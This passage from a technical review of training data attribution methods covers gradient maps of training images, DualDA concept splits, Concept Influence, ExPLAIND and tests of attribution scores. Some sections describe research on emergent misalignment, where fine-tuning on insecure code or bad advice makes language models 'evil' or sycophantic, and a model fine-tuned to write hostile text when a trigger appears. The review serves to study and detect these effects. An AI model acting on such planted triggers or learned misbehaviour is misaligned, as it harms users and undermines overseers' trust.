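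Bacha and George (2025) later made a similar claim in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They say they introduce the approach for image models, and that Koh and Liang hadn't recognised the derivative's potential for explanation. The hospital example contradicts the second statement. XDA had also produced heat maps of training photographs 20 months earlier, but Bacha and George don't mention it in their related work. Their contribution is a gradient method for photographs and a test of whether the marked pixels matter for further training.

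### Gradient maps of training photographs

Bacha and George start from GradCos, the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of the test image and the training image. When they tried influence functions instead, the top-ranked training images were often atypical ones with high loss, which made the explanations harder to understand.

Let $\hat g(x)$ be the loss gradient for input $x$, scaled to length 1. The value of pixel $j$ in the map is then

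$$\frac{\partial\, \text{score}_{\text{GradCos}}(x, x_i)}{\partial x_{ij}} = \hat g(x) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \hat g(x_i)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

The second factor describes how the pixel changes the direction in which the training image pushes the parameters, and it is the same for every test image. The first factor is the direction in which the test image would push the parameters, and it determines which of those changes matter for that test image.

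Suppose that a network has one parameter for dogs and one for people, and a training photograph contains both. Its loss gradient is (3, 4), where 3 is the strength of the dog and 4 that of the person. A test image of a dog has the gradient (1, 0), and a test image of a person has (0, 1):

| Test image | GradCos score | Derivative for the dog | Derivative for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.128 | −0.096 |
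| Person | 0.8 | −0.096 | 0.072 |

The same training photograph therefore gives opposite maps. Bacha and George found a similar pattern with a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Pascal VOC 2012. For a training photograph of a dog and a person, the map marked the dog when the test image showed a dog, and the person when the test image showed a person.

The values in such a map don't add up to the score. If we multiply the derivatives for the dog test image by the strengths 3 and 4, we get 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero, although the score is 0.6. The sum is zero because GradCos uses only the gradient's direction, so doubling the strength of both the dog and the person doesn't change the score. Strengthening only the person lowers the score for the dog because it turns the gradient away from the dog's direction.

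Raw maps of this kind look noisy because a tiny change to an image can switch many ReLU neurons on or off. Bacha and George therefore use SmoothGrad, which adds random noise $\epsilon_s$ to the training image and averages the resulting maps over $N$ noisy copies:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{s=1}^{N} \nabla_{x_i}\, \text{score}_{\text{GradCos}}(x,\, x_i + \epsilon_s)$$

For the Pascal VOC maps, they used 50 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the pixel range. The resulting maps are easier to read, but they acknowledge that some of what looks like noise may reflect what the network learned. Koh and Liang's invisible changes to training photographs suggest this is a real possibility.

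The maps can also help explain errors. When the network mistook a sheep for a dog, one of the two most harmful training images showed a dalmatian and the other showed a dog with a sheep. The map for the second image marked the dog.

### The ridge regression example

Bacha and George motivate their method with a linear model that has two features. Every training point except one has a second feature of zero. The exception is $(0, c)$, with the label $c$. For a test input $(0, t)$, ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights) predicts

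$$\frac{t c^2}{c^2 + \lambda}$$

With $c = 2$, $\lambda = 1$ and $t = 3$, the prediction is 2.4. Bacha and George write it as a sum over training points and features, and the second feature of the exceptional point contributes all 2.4. This is correct, because no other training point contains information about that feature.

Unlike the sum, their method for photographs is not a decomposition. If we apply GradCos to the same example, using the true value of 3 as the test label, the two loss gradients point in the same direction. The score is therefore at its maximum of 1, so every derivative is zero and the map is blank before smoothing.

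Differentiating the retrained model's prediction gives a third answer. If the training point's second feature rises from 2 to 2.1 and its label stays at 2, a smaller weight fits the point, and the prediction falls from 2.40 to about 2.33. The derivative for this feature is therefore negative, even though the feature supplies the whole prediction.

### One training step on part of an image

To test their maps, Bacha and George trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and kept the rest as a held-out pool. They picked 50 test images at random and, for each, the 20 held-out images with the highest GradCos scores, which gave 1,000 pairs. They then proceeded as follows:

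1. Compute the smoothed map of the held-out image for its test image.
2. Keep a certain percentage of the pixels with the highest values and replace the others with the dataset's average.
3. Train the network for one step on this masked image and record the change in the test image's loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same percentage of randomly chosen pixels and compare the results.

A negative change means that the step improved the prediction:

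| Pixels kept | Change in loss, random pixels | Change in loss, top pixels | Advantage of top pixels (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | 0.073 (0.030 to 0.116) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | 0.161 (0.108 to 0.215) |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 | 0.116 (0.068 to 0.164) |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | 0.058 (0.015 to 0.100) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | 0.021 (−0.016 to 0.057) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

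The top pixels did better than random ones at every percentage up to 60%, and the difference was no longer significant at 70%. This supports the maps, but random pixels are a weak baseline. A random 20% of an image is a set of scattered dots that make shapes hard to recognise, while the top pixels of a smoothed map probably form clusters on the object. Slightly more than half of the 0.161 advantage arose because the random dots made the prediction worse. A step on the full image helped almost three times as much as a step on the top 20%.

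A connected patch of the same size would be a fairer comparison. Keeping the top pixels from a map computed for a different test image would be even more informative. If those pixels worked just as well, the maps would only be highlighting the main object in each photograph, and their dependence on the test image would add nothing.

In their list of contributions, Bacha and George describe the experiment as a test by "masking training images and retraining", but the network takes only one further training step. GradCos is derived by approximating the effect of such a step, so it should work best for this kind of change. Experiments by Li and colleagues showed that a single step can rank training examples very differently from re-optimisation. The network had also never trained on the held-out images, so the experiment tests what it would learn next from parts of an image, not which parts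 of its training images shaped it.

The intervals may also be too narrow. They are calculated as if the 1,000 pairs were independent, but each test image appears in 20 of them.

### A shortcut that is absent from the test image

Gradient maps are particularly useful when the cause of an error doesn't appear in the test image. Bacha and George added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, left the test images unchanged, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to use the square and often classified sheep in the test images as cows.

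For one of these errors, they also made a Grad-CAM heat map of the test image. It mostly highlighted the sheep and couldn't mark the red square, because the test image didn't have one. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and the map of the top one was strongest on the square.

XDA could miss this shortcut because it starts from the products of the two images' activations. An embedding entry that responds only to the red square would be zero in the test image, so it would start with no relevance. GradCos can still give the square a large derivative, for the same reason that the person affected the score for the test image of a dog. Removing the square could make the training photograph's gradient more similar to the test sheep's. The square's derivative would then be negative, so a map that shows only the size of the derivatives doesn't show whether the marked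 region raised or lowered the score.

A person might have noticed the square by looking at the list of training images, since it was large, bright and always in the same corner. The map would be more useful for a shortcut that is harder to see. The published comparison also shows only one test image.

Bacha and George ran a larger experiment with dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10. They added a coloured patch to some of the training images of dogs, and trained a new network for each of 17 percentages from 0% to 100%. They then added the same patch to test images of ships. As the percentage of training dogs with the patch rose, the networks more often mistook these ships for dogs, and a larger share of the top 10% of pixels in the training maps fell inside the patch. The maps therefore reflected the networks' reliance on the shortcut, although the researchers examined only five ships for each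 percentage. A heat map of the ship could also have revealed the patch, because it was present in the test images.

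## Linking training data to concepts and model components

A gradient map can highlight a red square in a photograph of a sheep, but it doesn't show whether the network has a neuron for red squares or which training photographs led it to develop one. A network may also learn to represent a concept from some training examples and learn from others whether that concept is evidence for or against a class. For example, it might learn to detect grass from photographs of cows and golf courses, but learn only from photographs of wolves that grass is evidence for "wolf".

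Retraining the whole network without certain photographs would show whether a concept still develops, but researchers usually compute scores from a single training run, which takes less computation. DualDA's scores can be split by concept, Concept Influence estimates how a training example affects a concept's activation, and ExPLAIND divides a prediction among training examples, parameters and training steps. As with CRP's reference images, a high score may mean only that an example activates a concept, so it matters whether retraining confirms the scores.

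### Splitting a DualDA score by concept

In an appendix, Yolcu and colleagues divide a training example's DualDA score among concepts. They represent concept $k$ by a direction $v_k$ of length 1 in embedding space, which could come from a linear probe. The dot product $f(x) \cdot v_k$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the test input, and the concept's share of the score is

$$\text{score}_{\text{DualDA}}(x, x_i \mid k) = \lambda_{ic}\,\big(f(x_i) \cdot v_k\big)\big(f(x) \cdot v_k\big)$$

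The coefficient $\lambda_{ic}$ is the same as in the full score. (The appendix prints a different coefficient, apparently by mistake.)

The shares add up to the full score if the directions form an orthonormal basis, which means that they are at right angles to each other, have length 1, and are as numerous as the embedding entries. Suppose that the test embedding is (2, 1), the training embedding is (1, 2) and the coefficient is 1, so the score is 4. Here are the shares for three pairs of directions:

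| Directions | First share | Second share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) | 4.4 | −0.4 | 4 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

The directions in the last row overlap, so the sum counts part of the similarity twice. The other two pairs give the correct total, but their shares are very different. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the directions match anything the network uses.

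The probe directions for fur and ears aren't necessarily at right angles. A sparse autoencoder usually has more directions than the layer has neurons, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. For a single concept, one can still split the score exactly into the concept's share and a remainder for everything else in the embedding.

The individual neurons of the embedding always form an orthonormal basis. Yolcu and colleagues used them to explain an ImageNet picture of a turtle and its highest-scoring training image. They took the three neurons with the largest shares and found the nine training images that activated each one most. One neuron responded mostly to turtles, another to shells, domes, helmets and lamps, and the third to scaly or dimpled surfaces such as golf balls, reptile skin and artichokes. They then used XDA's backward passes to map each neuron's share onto both pictures.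 They warn that these maps can be diffuse, because many neurons encode several concepts or only part of one.

If one adds up concept $k$'s shares over all the training examples, the result is

$$(w_c \cdot v_k)\,\big(f(x) \cdot v_k\big)$$

Each share therefore reflects how much one training image contributed to the weight that the last layer gives the concept. The shares help show which training images made domed shapes count as evidence for "turtle", at least in the support vector machine that DualDA fits.

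The concept split doesn't show which data taught the network to detect domed shapes, because DualDA holds the feature extractor fixed. A photograph of a cathedral dome may have helped create the neuron for domed shapes and still appear as an opponent, because its label isn't "turtle". Yolcu and colleagues illustrate the split only with the turtle and don't test it by retraining.

### Concept Influence

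Influence functions usually estimate how a training example affects the loss on a test input. For a language model, that loss depends on the exact words of one response, so the highest-scoring training texts often share words or topics with it. This makes it harder to learn why a model gives malicious advice in general. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the effect on a concept's activation rather than on the loss.

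Let $a(x)$ be the activations of one layer and $v$ the concept's direction in that layer, which can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The concept's activation is $v \cdot a(x)$, and the score is

$$\text{score}_{\text{CI}}(x, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i)$$

A positive score means that giving the training example more weight should raise the concept's activation. The published formula leaves out the minus sign, so its scores have the opposite meaning.

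Kowal and colleagues' formula still contains a test input $x$, because the gradient of the activation depends on $x$, although they describe the method as replacing individual test examples with concepts. In their main experiments, they took $x$ from the fine-tuned model's own responses and averaged the gradients over the few that showed the trait being studied most strongly.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also uses influence functions to trace parts of a language model to training data. Its main example is induction heads, which are attention heads that help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

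### From influence to a simple dot product

Kowal and colleagues show how much cheaper scores follow from their formula if one leaves out parts of it. Let $J_x$ and $J_i$ be the matrices of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the parameters, for the test input and the training example. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The derivation has four steps:

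1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the score becomes $-v^\top J_x J_i^\top g_i$.
2. Replace the matrix $J_x J_i^\top$ with the identity as well, which leaves $-v \cdot g_i$. The test input no longer appears.
3. The vector $-g_i$ is the direction in which the activations would have to move to lower the training loss. Approximate it by the activations for the training response minus the activations for the model's own response to the same prompt. The dot product of this difference with $v$ is the projection difference, which Runjin Chen and colleagues had proposed in 2025.
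4. Leave out the model's own response. The result, called the vector filter, is the dot product of $v$ with the activations for the training response.

Kowal and colleagues call the scores that need less computation first-order approximations, but don't bound the error. The matrix in the second step describes how a parameter change caused by the training example carries over to the test input. Replacing it with the identity assumes that the change carries over the same way for every pair of texts, which is unlikely.

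The vector filter measures only how strongly a training text activates the concept. As Kowal and colleagues note, it gives a high score even to text that resembles what the model already writes, from which the model would learn little. The projection difference corrects for this, but the model first has to write its own response to every training prompt. These are the times for 1,000 training examples:

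| Method | What it measures | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Estimated effect on the test loss | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on the concept's activation | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | How much more the training response activates the concept than the model's own response does | 142 |
| Vector filter | How strongly the training response activates the concept | 57 |

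The first two times don't include preparing the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger.

### Removing the data and retraining

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics. They called this emergent misalignment. Kowal and colleagues used it to test whether the scores identify the training examples responsible:

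1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets. Half of the responses in each were harmless. The others contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mistakes in school mathematics.
2. They ranked the training examples by their scores for "evil" or "sycophancy".
3. They removed the highest-ranked examples, or kept only those, and fine-tuned the model again.
4. Another language model rated the new model's responses for the trait from 0 to 100.

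Removing the highest-ranked examples generally lowered the rating, and keeping only those raised it. Training Qwen on just the top 10–20% could make it more evil than training it on the whole dataset. With insecure code, for example, the rating was about 1 for the whole dataset, and the selected examples produced ratings about ten times as high.

Concept Influence worked best for Qwen's "evil" rating on all four datasets, but the projection difference did better for Qwen's sycophancy when the training data was opinions or medical advice. For Llama, every method that uses the concept's direction did better than ordinary influence functions, and the simple vector filter worked well.

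The difference between activation and influence is clearest in the mathematics dataset, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the examples that made Qwen more evil, while Concept Influence found them. A wrong answer to a sum probably doesn't activate "evil" much, but training on many such answers can still make the model behave worse.

The researchers retrained the model, so these experiments are good evidence that the selected examples changed its behaviour, but they are weaker evidence for the exact ranking. Half of each dataset was harmless, so any method that separated the two halves would have produced a more evil model than the full dataset did. Comparing the top examples with a random sample from the bad half would show whether the ranking does more than separate the halves.

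The experiments also don't show that the fine-tuning data created the concept of evil. The vector filter works with activations from before fine-tuning, so the model must already have had a useful direction for "evil". It presumably acquired this direction from its original training data, which Kowal and colleagues didn't search. The fine-tuning examples seem to have made the model act on an existing concept. The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers rated the retrained models' responses and didn't measure the concept's activation.

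### Filtering ordinary training data

Kowal and colleagues also tested the scores on OpenAssistant Conversations, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. The researchers then trained on only the examples each method ranked as safest.

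The vector filter did best. With the safest 5% of the data, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its evil rating was only 0.8. Concept Influence did better than influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. It did slightly worse when they kept very little, but that difference was within the error bars.

The simplest score may have worked here because openly toxic text both activates "evil" and trains the model to write such text. But some of the improvement could have come from training on less data, since the evil rating rose with the amount of data. All the ratings were also very low on a scale that goes up to 100.

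### Grouping examples by concept

A list of influential training texts doesn't show what the texts have in common. Kowal and colleagues therefore grouped the texts by the sparse autoencoder features they activated and added up the influence scores in each group. For a response that recommended violent revenge but also mentioned privacy and identity checks, influence functions gave the highest ranks to features such as "legal terms" and "tax relief", while Concept Influence gave them to features for historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

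Concept Influence measures changes in activation and influence functions measure changes in loss, so it means little that the top Concept Influence feature scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top influence function feature. Retraining gives better evidence. When the researchers removed whole groups of training data and fine-tuned again, the groups chosen by Concept Influence had a stronger effect on the evil rating than those chosen by influence functions, especially when they made up 25–80% of the data.

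These groups are convenient for sorting the texts, but they aren't necessarily concepts that the fine-tuned model uses. The autoencoder came from Gemma, while the experiment used a Qwen model. The groups are also broad. The top 20% of features covered about 70% of the training examples for Concept Influence and about 50% for influence functions.

A smaller experiment comes closer to tracing a concept that training created. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 33 million parameters to write hostile text whenever a prompt contained a trigger. They then used crosscoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, to compare the model before and after fine-tuning and find new directions. Concept Influence scores for these directions separated the training examples with the trigger from the others with an average precision of 0.946, where random ranking would give 0.5.

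These directions appeared only after fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning data as a whole probably created them. The experiment provides less evidence about single examples, because the researchers measured whether the scores found the trigger texts but didn't retrain the model without those texts. A direction that responds to the trigger would also be active on the trigger texts, so the vector filter might have found them just as well.

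### Following the whole training run

*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a prediction among all the steps of the training run that led to it. The method builds on earlier work on path kernels. Domingos showed in 2020 that a model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, which predicts by adding up similarities to training examples. Bell and colleagues found an exact version in 2023, and *ExPLAIND* extends it to AdamW, an optimizer that many modern networks use.

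The final prediction equals the untrained model's prediction plus the changes from all the training steps. In each step, the parameters move a little, and the prediction changes by this movement times the average gradient of the prediction along the way. The movement is itself a sum, with one part from each training example and one part from weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Substituting this sum gives

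$$f_{\text{final}}(x) = f_{\text{initial}}(x) + \sum_s \sum_p \bar g_{sp}(x)\,\Big(\sum_i u_{sp}(x_i) + d_{sp}\Big)$$

Here $\bar g_{sp}(x)$ is the average gradient for parameter $p$ during step $s$, $u_{sp}(x_i)$ is the part of the parameter's movement that comes from training example $x_i$, and $d_{sp}$ is the part from weight decay. One can add up the terms for a layer, a group of training examples or a period of training. TracIn also multiplies gradients from different points in training, but its scores don't add up exactly to a prediction.

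Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, which starts at 1, and its prediction is $\theta^2$. In a single step, training example A moves the parameter by +3 and B moves it by −1, so it ends at 3 and the prediction rises from 1 to 9. The gradient, $2\theta$, rises from 2 to 6 during the step and averages 4. A's contribution is therefore 4 · 3 = 12 and B's is 4 · (−1) = −4. These add up to 8, the exact change in the prediction. Using only the gradient at the start would have given 6 and −2, which add up to 4.

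Even exact scores don't show how the prediction would change if an example were removed. If B had been missing, the parameter would have ended at 4 and the prediction would have been 16. Removing B raises the prediction by 7, although B's score is −4. In a real training run, removing an example would also change every later step. AdamW divides each parameter's movement by a running measure of recent gradients from all the examples. Removing an example would change this measure too, but ExPLAIND treats it as given.

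In practice, one has to approximate the average gradient from a limited number of points along each step. With 10 points, the decomposition reproduced 74.8% of a small transformer's predictions. With 100 points, it reproduced all the predictions of this transformer and of two image classifiers.

### Cost and findings

A full decomposition has one term for each combination of step, parameter, training example and output. The small transformer had 4,000 training examples and took 1,939 steps, so its decomposition has almost 8 million terms for each parameter and output. Training and retraining the models in Eichin and colleagues' experiments took less than 5 hours on part of a graphics processor, but computing the scores once took about 20 hours on a larger one.

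Someone interested only in the layers can save time by adding up the training examples' gradients before multiplying. Skipping some of the steps also saves time. For a small digit classifier, the decomposition stayed accurate with about 40% of them skipped.

The transformer had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It showed grokking, meaning it memorised the training examples long before it could solve new ones. It answered almost all the training examples correctly by step 800, but didn't reach 100% on test examples until step 1,939. According to the scores, the output layer had the most influence during memorisation. The middle layers then became more influential, and the input embeddings gained influence last. Eichin and colleagues concluded that the middle layers first learned a general way to represent the sums, and the outer layers then adapted to it.

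They tested this by copying the trained attention layer and the layer after it into a new network and setting all the other parameters at random. The new network learned to solve unseen sums within 200 steps and skipped memorisation. This is good evidence that those layers contain something reusable, but it doesn't show which training examples created it, because the researchers didn't change the training data.

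The scores for how individual training examples affected each other followed regular cycles that depended on the examples' sums, and these cycles became clearer during training. This suggests the network had learned the circular structure of the task, but the pattern comes from the whole dataset and can't be traced to a few influential examples.

Eichin and colleagues also applied ExPLAIND to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They found that its multilayer perceptrons accounted for most of the improvement until about step 60,000, after which the attention layers became more important. They had only 37 saved copies of the model and not the original training batches, so they ran one new training step from each copy on a similar batch. The decomposition was extremely accurate for these new steps, but it doesn't show which of the original texts the model learned from.

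### Could ExPLAIND trace a concept?

The same derivation works for hidden activations. One could choose a concept's direction $v$ and divide the activation $v \cdot a(x)$ among the training examples, steps and parameters. This would show which examples strengthened the concept's activation on a given input, and when. Neither DualDA nor Concept Influence can do this. Eichin and colleagues prove that the decomposition exists, but their experiments apply it only to predictions and losses.

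The result would still need careful interpretation, because a direction that represents turtle shells in the finished network might have represented something else, or nothing recognisable, early in training. ExPLAIND also doesn't score the parts of an input, so it couldn't show whether the shell or the background of a training photograph had strengthened the concept.

Retraining tests are also a reason for caution about ExPLAIND's scores for training data. Eichin and colleagues retrained two small image classifiers on random subsets of their training images and compared the new outputs with predictions based on the scores. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the correlation was only 0.06, about the same as for TracIn and a single-model version of TRAK (both 0.05). For the digit classifier, TRAK did better than ExPLAIND except when the researchers removed only about 0.1% of the images.

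The parameter scores did better in a pruning test, in which the researchers kept the highest-scoring weights of a small network and set the other 70–99% to zero. The pruned network was about as accurate as one pruned with an established method that retrains after each round, and its outputs stayed closer to the original network's.

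## Where these explanations mislead, and how they are tested

ExPLAIND's scores did well in a pruning test but badly in a retraining test, so a method's success depends on the test. Nobody knows the true set of training images behind a prediction, so researchers check the scores by assuming part of the answer, planting an artificial one in the training data, or retraining the network to see what changes.

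### Tests of training-example scores

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues proposed the identical class test in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2021). It requires the strongest proponents of a "wolf" prediction to be labelled "wolf". Yolcu and colleagues applied it to the top five training images. A method that returned five random wolves would get a perfect score. DualDA can hardly fail, because its formula normally allows only wolves to be proponents of "wolf". The test would also count a fox photograph as an error, even if the network had learned to detect pointed ears from it.

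In the identical subclass test, also by Hanawa and colleagues, researchers merge dissimilar classes, such as foxes and whales, under one label and train a new network. The training images that an explanation method ranks highest for a test image of a fox should then be foxes, even though whales now have the same label. However, a method that looks for similar images would pass whether or not those images influenced the prediction.

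To test mislabelling detection, researchers change some labels at random, train a network, and rank the training images by self-influence, the score a method gives each image for its influence on the network's prediction for that same image. A network usually has to memorise a wolf labelled "fox", so its prediction for that image should depend heavily on the image itself. The ranking scores 1 if all the mislabelled images come first, and about 0.5 if the order is random. A method can do well on this test by finding unusual images, so success is weak evidence that it can explain predictions for new images.

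Shortcut detection comes closer to testing explanations against a known cause. Yolcu and colleagues marked some training images of one class with a small box or a frame. They then added the same mark to test images of other classes and kept those that the network assigned to the marked class. The marked training images should have the highest scores for these errors. Picking training images that resemble the test image also helps on this test, but the mark probably caused most of the errors, so finding images that share it is closer to finding the cause.

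The linear datamodeling score (LDS) requires retraining. Researchers draw random subsets $S_1, S_2, \dots$ of the training data and train a network on each. They then compare the logits of these networks with the summed scores of the examples in each subset:

$$\text{LDS}(x) = \rho\Big(\Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j} \text{score}(x, x_i)\Big\}_j,\; \big\{\text{logit}_c^{(j)}(x)\big\}_j\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation and $\text{logit}_c^{(j)}$ comes from the network trained on $S_j$. If three subsets have summed scores of 5, 2 and 1 and the logits are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the LDS is 1 because the rankings match, although the scores greatly exaggerate the differences. Chen and colleagues show that, under several approximations, the LDS equals the correlation between the estimated and exact influences across the whole training set. When influence is spread over thousands of examples, a method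 can therefore get the overall pattern right and still rank the wrong images highest.

The two remaining tests use a single ranking of the training images, based on each image's absolute scores averaged over all test images. Coreset selection retrains the network on only the highest-ranked images, and it should remain accurate. Adversarial pruning keeps only the lowest-ranked images, and accuracy should fall. Neither test evaluates the explanation of an individual prediction.

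### How DualDA performed

Yolcu and colleagues ran nine methods through these seven tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AwA2. DualDA had the fourth-best average rank on MNIST, the second-best on CIFAR-10 and the best on AwA2. It had the third-best LDS on AwA2, even though it isn't designed to predict the effects of retraining.

DualDA's most impressive result was a perfect score for shortcut detection on AwA2, where representer points scored about 0.2 and all the other methods failed almost completely. But DualDA had an advantage, because all its proponents belong to the predicted class. It only had to separate the marked images from the unmarked ones in that class, while most other methods had to find the marked images among all 50 kinds of animal.

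Representer points had the same advantage, so that advantage can't be the whole explanation. Representer points and DualDA also use different coefficients. A mark makes an image easy to classify, so representer points give the image a coefficient close to zero. DualDA can do the same when the parameter $C$ is high, but not when it is very low. On MNIST, DualDA failed to find the shortcut when $C$ was 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00001, but had a perfect score when $C$ was $10^{-9}$.

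A low $C$ also raised DualDA's result in the subclass test, from 0.72 to 0.96 on MNIST and from 0.45 to 0.70 on AwA2, but made little difference on CIFAR-10. This fits the concern about resemblance, because a low $C$ makes DualDA's ranking depend mostly on similarity. A high $C$ worked better for mislabelling detection on AwA2 and for coreset selection.

With the best $C$ for each measure, DualDA was in the top three on six of nine measures on MNIST, all nine on CIFAR-10 and eight on AwA2. (Coreset selection and pruning each count twice, once at 10% of the data and once as an average.) These counts favour DualDA because the other methods ran with fixed settings. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut also couldn't choose $C$ by checking which value reveals it. They could plant an artificial shortcut in a copy of the training data and choose the value that best reveals it, but that value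 might not be the best for the unknown shortcut.

### What the retrained networks show

The accuracy of the retrained networks raises doubts about the pruning test. The table shows the test accuracy, in percent, of networks that Yolcu and colleagues trained on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked 10% of the images:

| Dataset | Ranking method | Highest-ranked 10% | Lowest-ranked 10% |
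|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DualDA, C = 10⁻⁹ | 40.8 | 53.3 |
| MNIST | DualDA, C = 10 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| MNIST | LiSSA | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | DualDA, C = 10⁻⁹ | 22.7 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | DualDA, C = 10 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | LiSSA | 68.7 | 71.2 |
| AwA2 | DualDA, C = 10⁻⁹ | 57.0 | 53.4 |
| AwA2 | DualDA, C = 10 | 87.1 | 12.1 |
| AwA2 | LiSSA | 16.3 | 9.2 |

On MNIST, DualDA with $C = 10^{-9}$ had the best pruning result of any method. The network trained without its top-ranked images was 53.3% accurate, far below the next-lowest accuracy of 72.7%. But the network trained on the top images of the same ranking was even less accurate, so the pruning result doesn't show that the removed images contained essential information. Both ends of the ranking made poor training sets, perhaps because some digits were much more common at one end than at the other.

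In the coreset test on CIFAR-10, LiSSA's highest-ranked images produced a more accurate network than any other method's highest-ranked images, but LiSSA's lowest-ranked images produced a slightly better one. High LiSSA scores on this dataset don't seem to identify images that are especially useful for training.

The seemingly clear difference on AwA2 between DualDA's top and bottom images when $C = 10$ may arise because the subsets of low-ranked images lacked whole classes. Accuracy rose almost in step with the share of low-ranked images kept: 12% with a tenth of the images, 26% with a fifth, 37% with three tenths and 51% with four tenths. This is roughly the pattern expected if each subset contained only some of the 50 kinds of animal, because a network that has seen only five kinds can't recognise the other 45. With a high $C$, most images have a score of exactly zero and tie for last place.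 If the software left tied images in their original order, and the dataset lists them by animal, the smaller subsets would be missing whole classes. Counting the classes in each subset would show whether this happened. LiSSA's accuracy on AwA2 followed a similar pattern, so its ranking may also have separated the classes.

### When the explained layer is a substitute

DualDA explains a support vector machine (SVM) instead of the network's last layer, although Yolcu and colleagues found that the two had closely matching weights, logits and predictions. They also tried to make representer points as sparse as DualDA by keeping only the largest coefficients, but on MNIST and AwA2 the match was already poor at the mildest level of sparsity they tested. When a method spreads its scores over many images, the top few therefore don't represent the whole list.

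Even when the match is close, an explanation can credit the wrong training images. In the example with two wolves and a fox, the SVM's weight vector for "wolf" is (0.5, −0.5) when $C = 1$ and (0.08, −0.02) when $C = 0.02$. The cosine similarity is 0.86 between these vectors and 1 between the logits, and both SVMs predict "wolf". But the strongest proponent is wolf 1 in one case and wolf 2 in the other.

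Even with identical weights, the credit given to each training example could differ. Wolf 1 has the embedding (1, 0) and wolf 2 has (3, 0), so giving wolf 1 a coefficient of 0.5 adds the same amount to the weight vector as giving wolf 2 a coefficient of 1/6. Replacing one with the other would leave the classifier unchanged but move all the credit to the other photograph. This can happen whenever there are more training examples than embedding entries. AwA2 has about 37,000 images and a ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 entries, so infinitely many sets of coefficients produce the same last layer, and the SVM's training objective selects one of them.

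There is an argument for using an SVM to choose the training examples. In their first paper on the method, Yolcu and colleagues cite a proof by Lyu and Li that gradient descent with the standard classification loss approaches a maximum-margin solution, under conditions that include separable classes. An SVM also maximises the margin, so its support vectors may resemble the examples that mattered most late in the network's training. But the proof doesn't cover every architecture, and it describes training that continues indefinitely, while real training runs stop after a finite number of steps.

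Treating the feature extractor as fixed is another limitation, because even images with a score of zero helped train it. A useful test would be to remove the same images and retrain only the last layer in one run and the whole network in another. If DualDA predicted the effect of removal well in the first run but badly in the second, the error would come from treating the extractor as fixed.

Concept explanations involve a similar compromise. According to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026), checking whether such an explanation is faithful requires a surrogate that combines the concepts to compute the output. A simpler surrogate is easier to understand but less faithful.

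### Why influence estimates fail

Influence functions don't need a surrogate, but they often predict the effects of retraining poorly. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* describes a trade-off in which methods that retrain many models are accurate but need too much compute, while gradient-based methods need little but often fail for non-convex models.

A non-convex loss can have many minima. Removing a training photograph may shift the current minimum slightly, but a fresh training run could also end in a different one. Influence functions describe only the small shift. *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) draws this distinction and reports that the estimates agreed poorly with leave-one-out retraining. They agreed well with how the trained network would change if one reduced the photograph's influence while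 penalising changes to the network's parameters and to its outputs on the training data. A score that disagrees with retraining may therefore still be calculated correctly. It may describe a change to the existing network when the user wanted to know what another network would have learned.

Randomness in training makes even retraining results hard to interpret. Suppose three training runs with a photograph give logits of 4, 5 and 6, and three runs without it give 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. Including the photograph raises the average logit by 0.5, but comparing one run from each group could give a difference anywhere from −1.5 to +2.5.

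*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the distribution of a model's outputs across training runs depends on the data. A training photograph might leave the average output unchanged but make the outputs vary less, and a score for the average alone would miss this effect. The paper also derives influence functions from this view without requiring a convex loss, which helps explain why they can be useful for deep networks.

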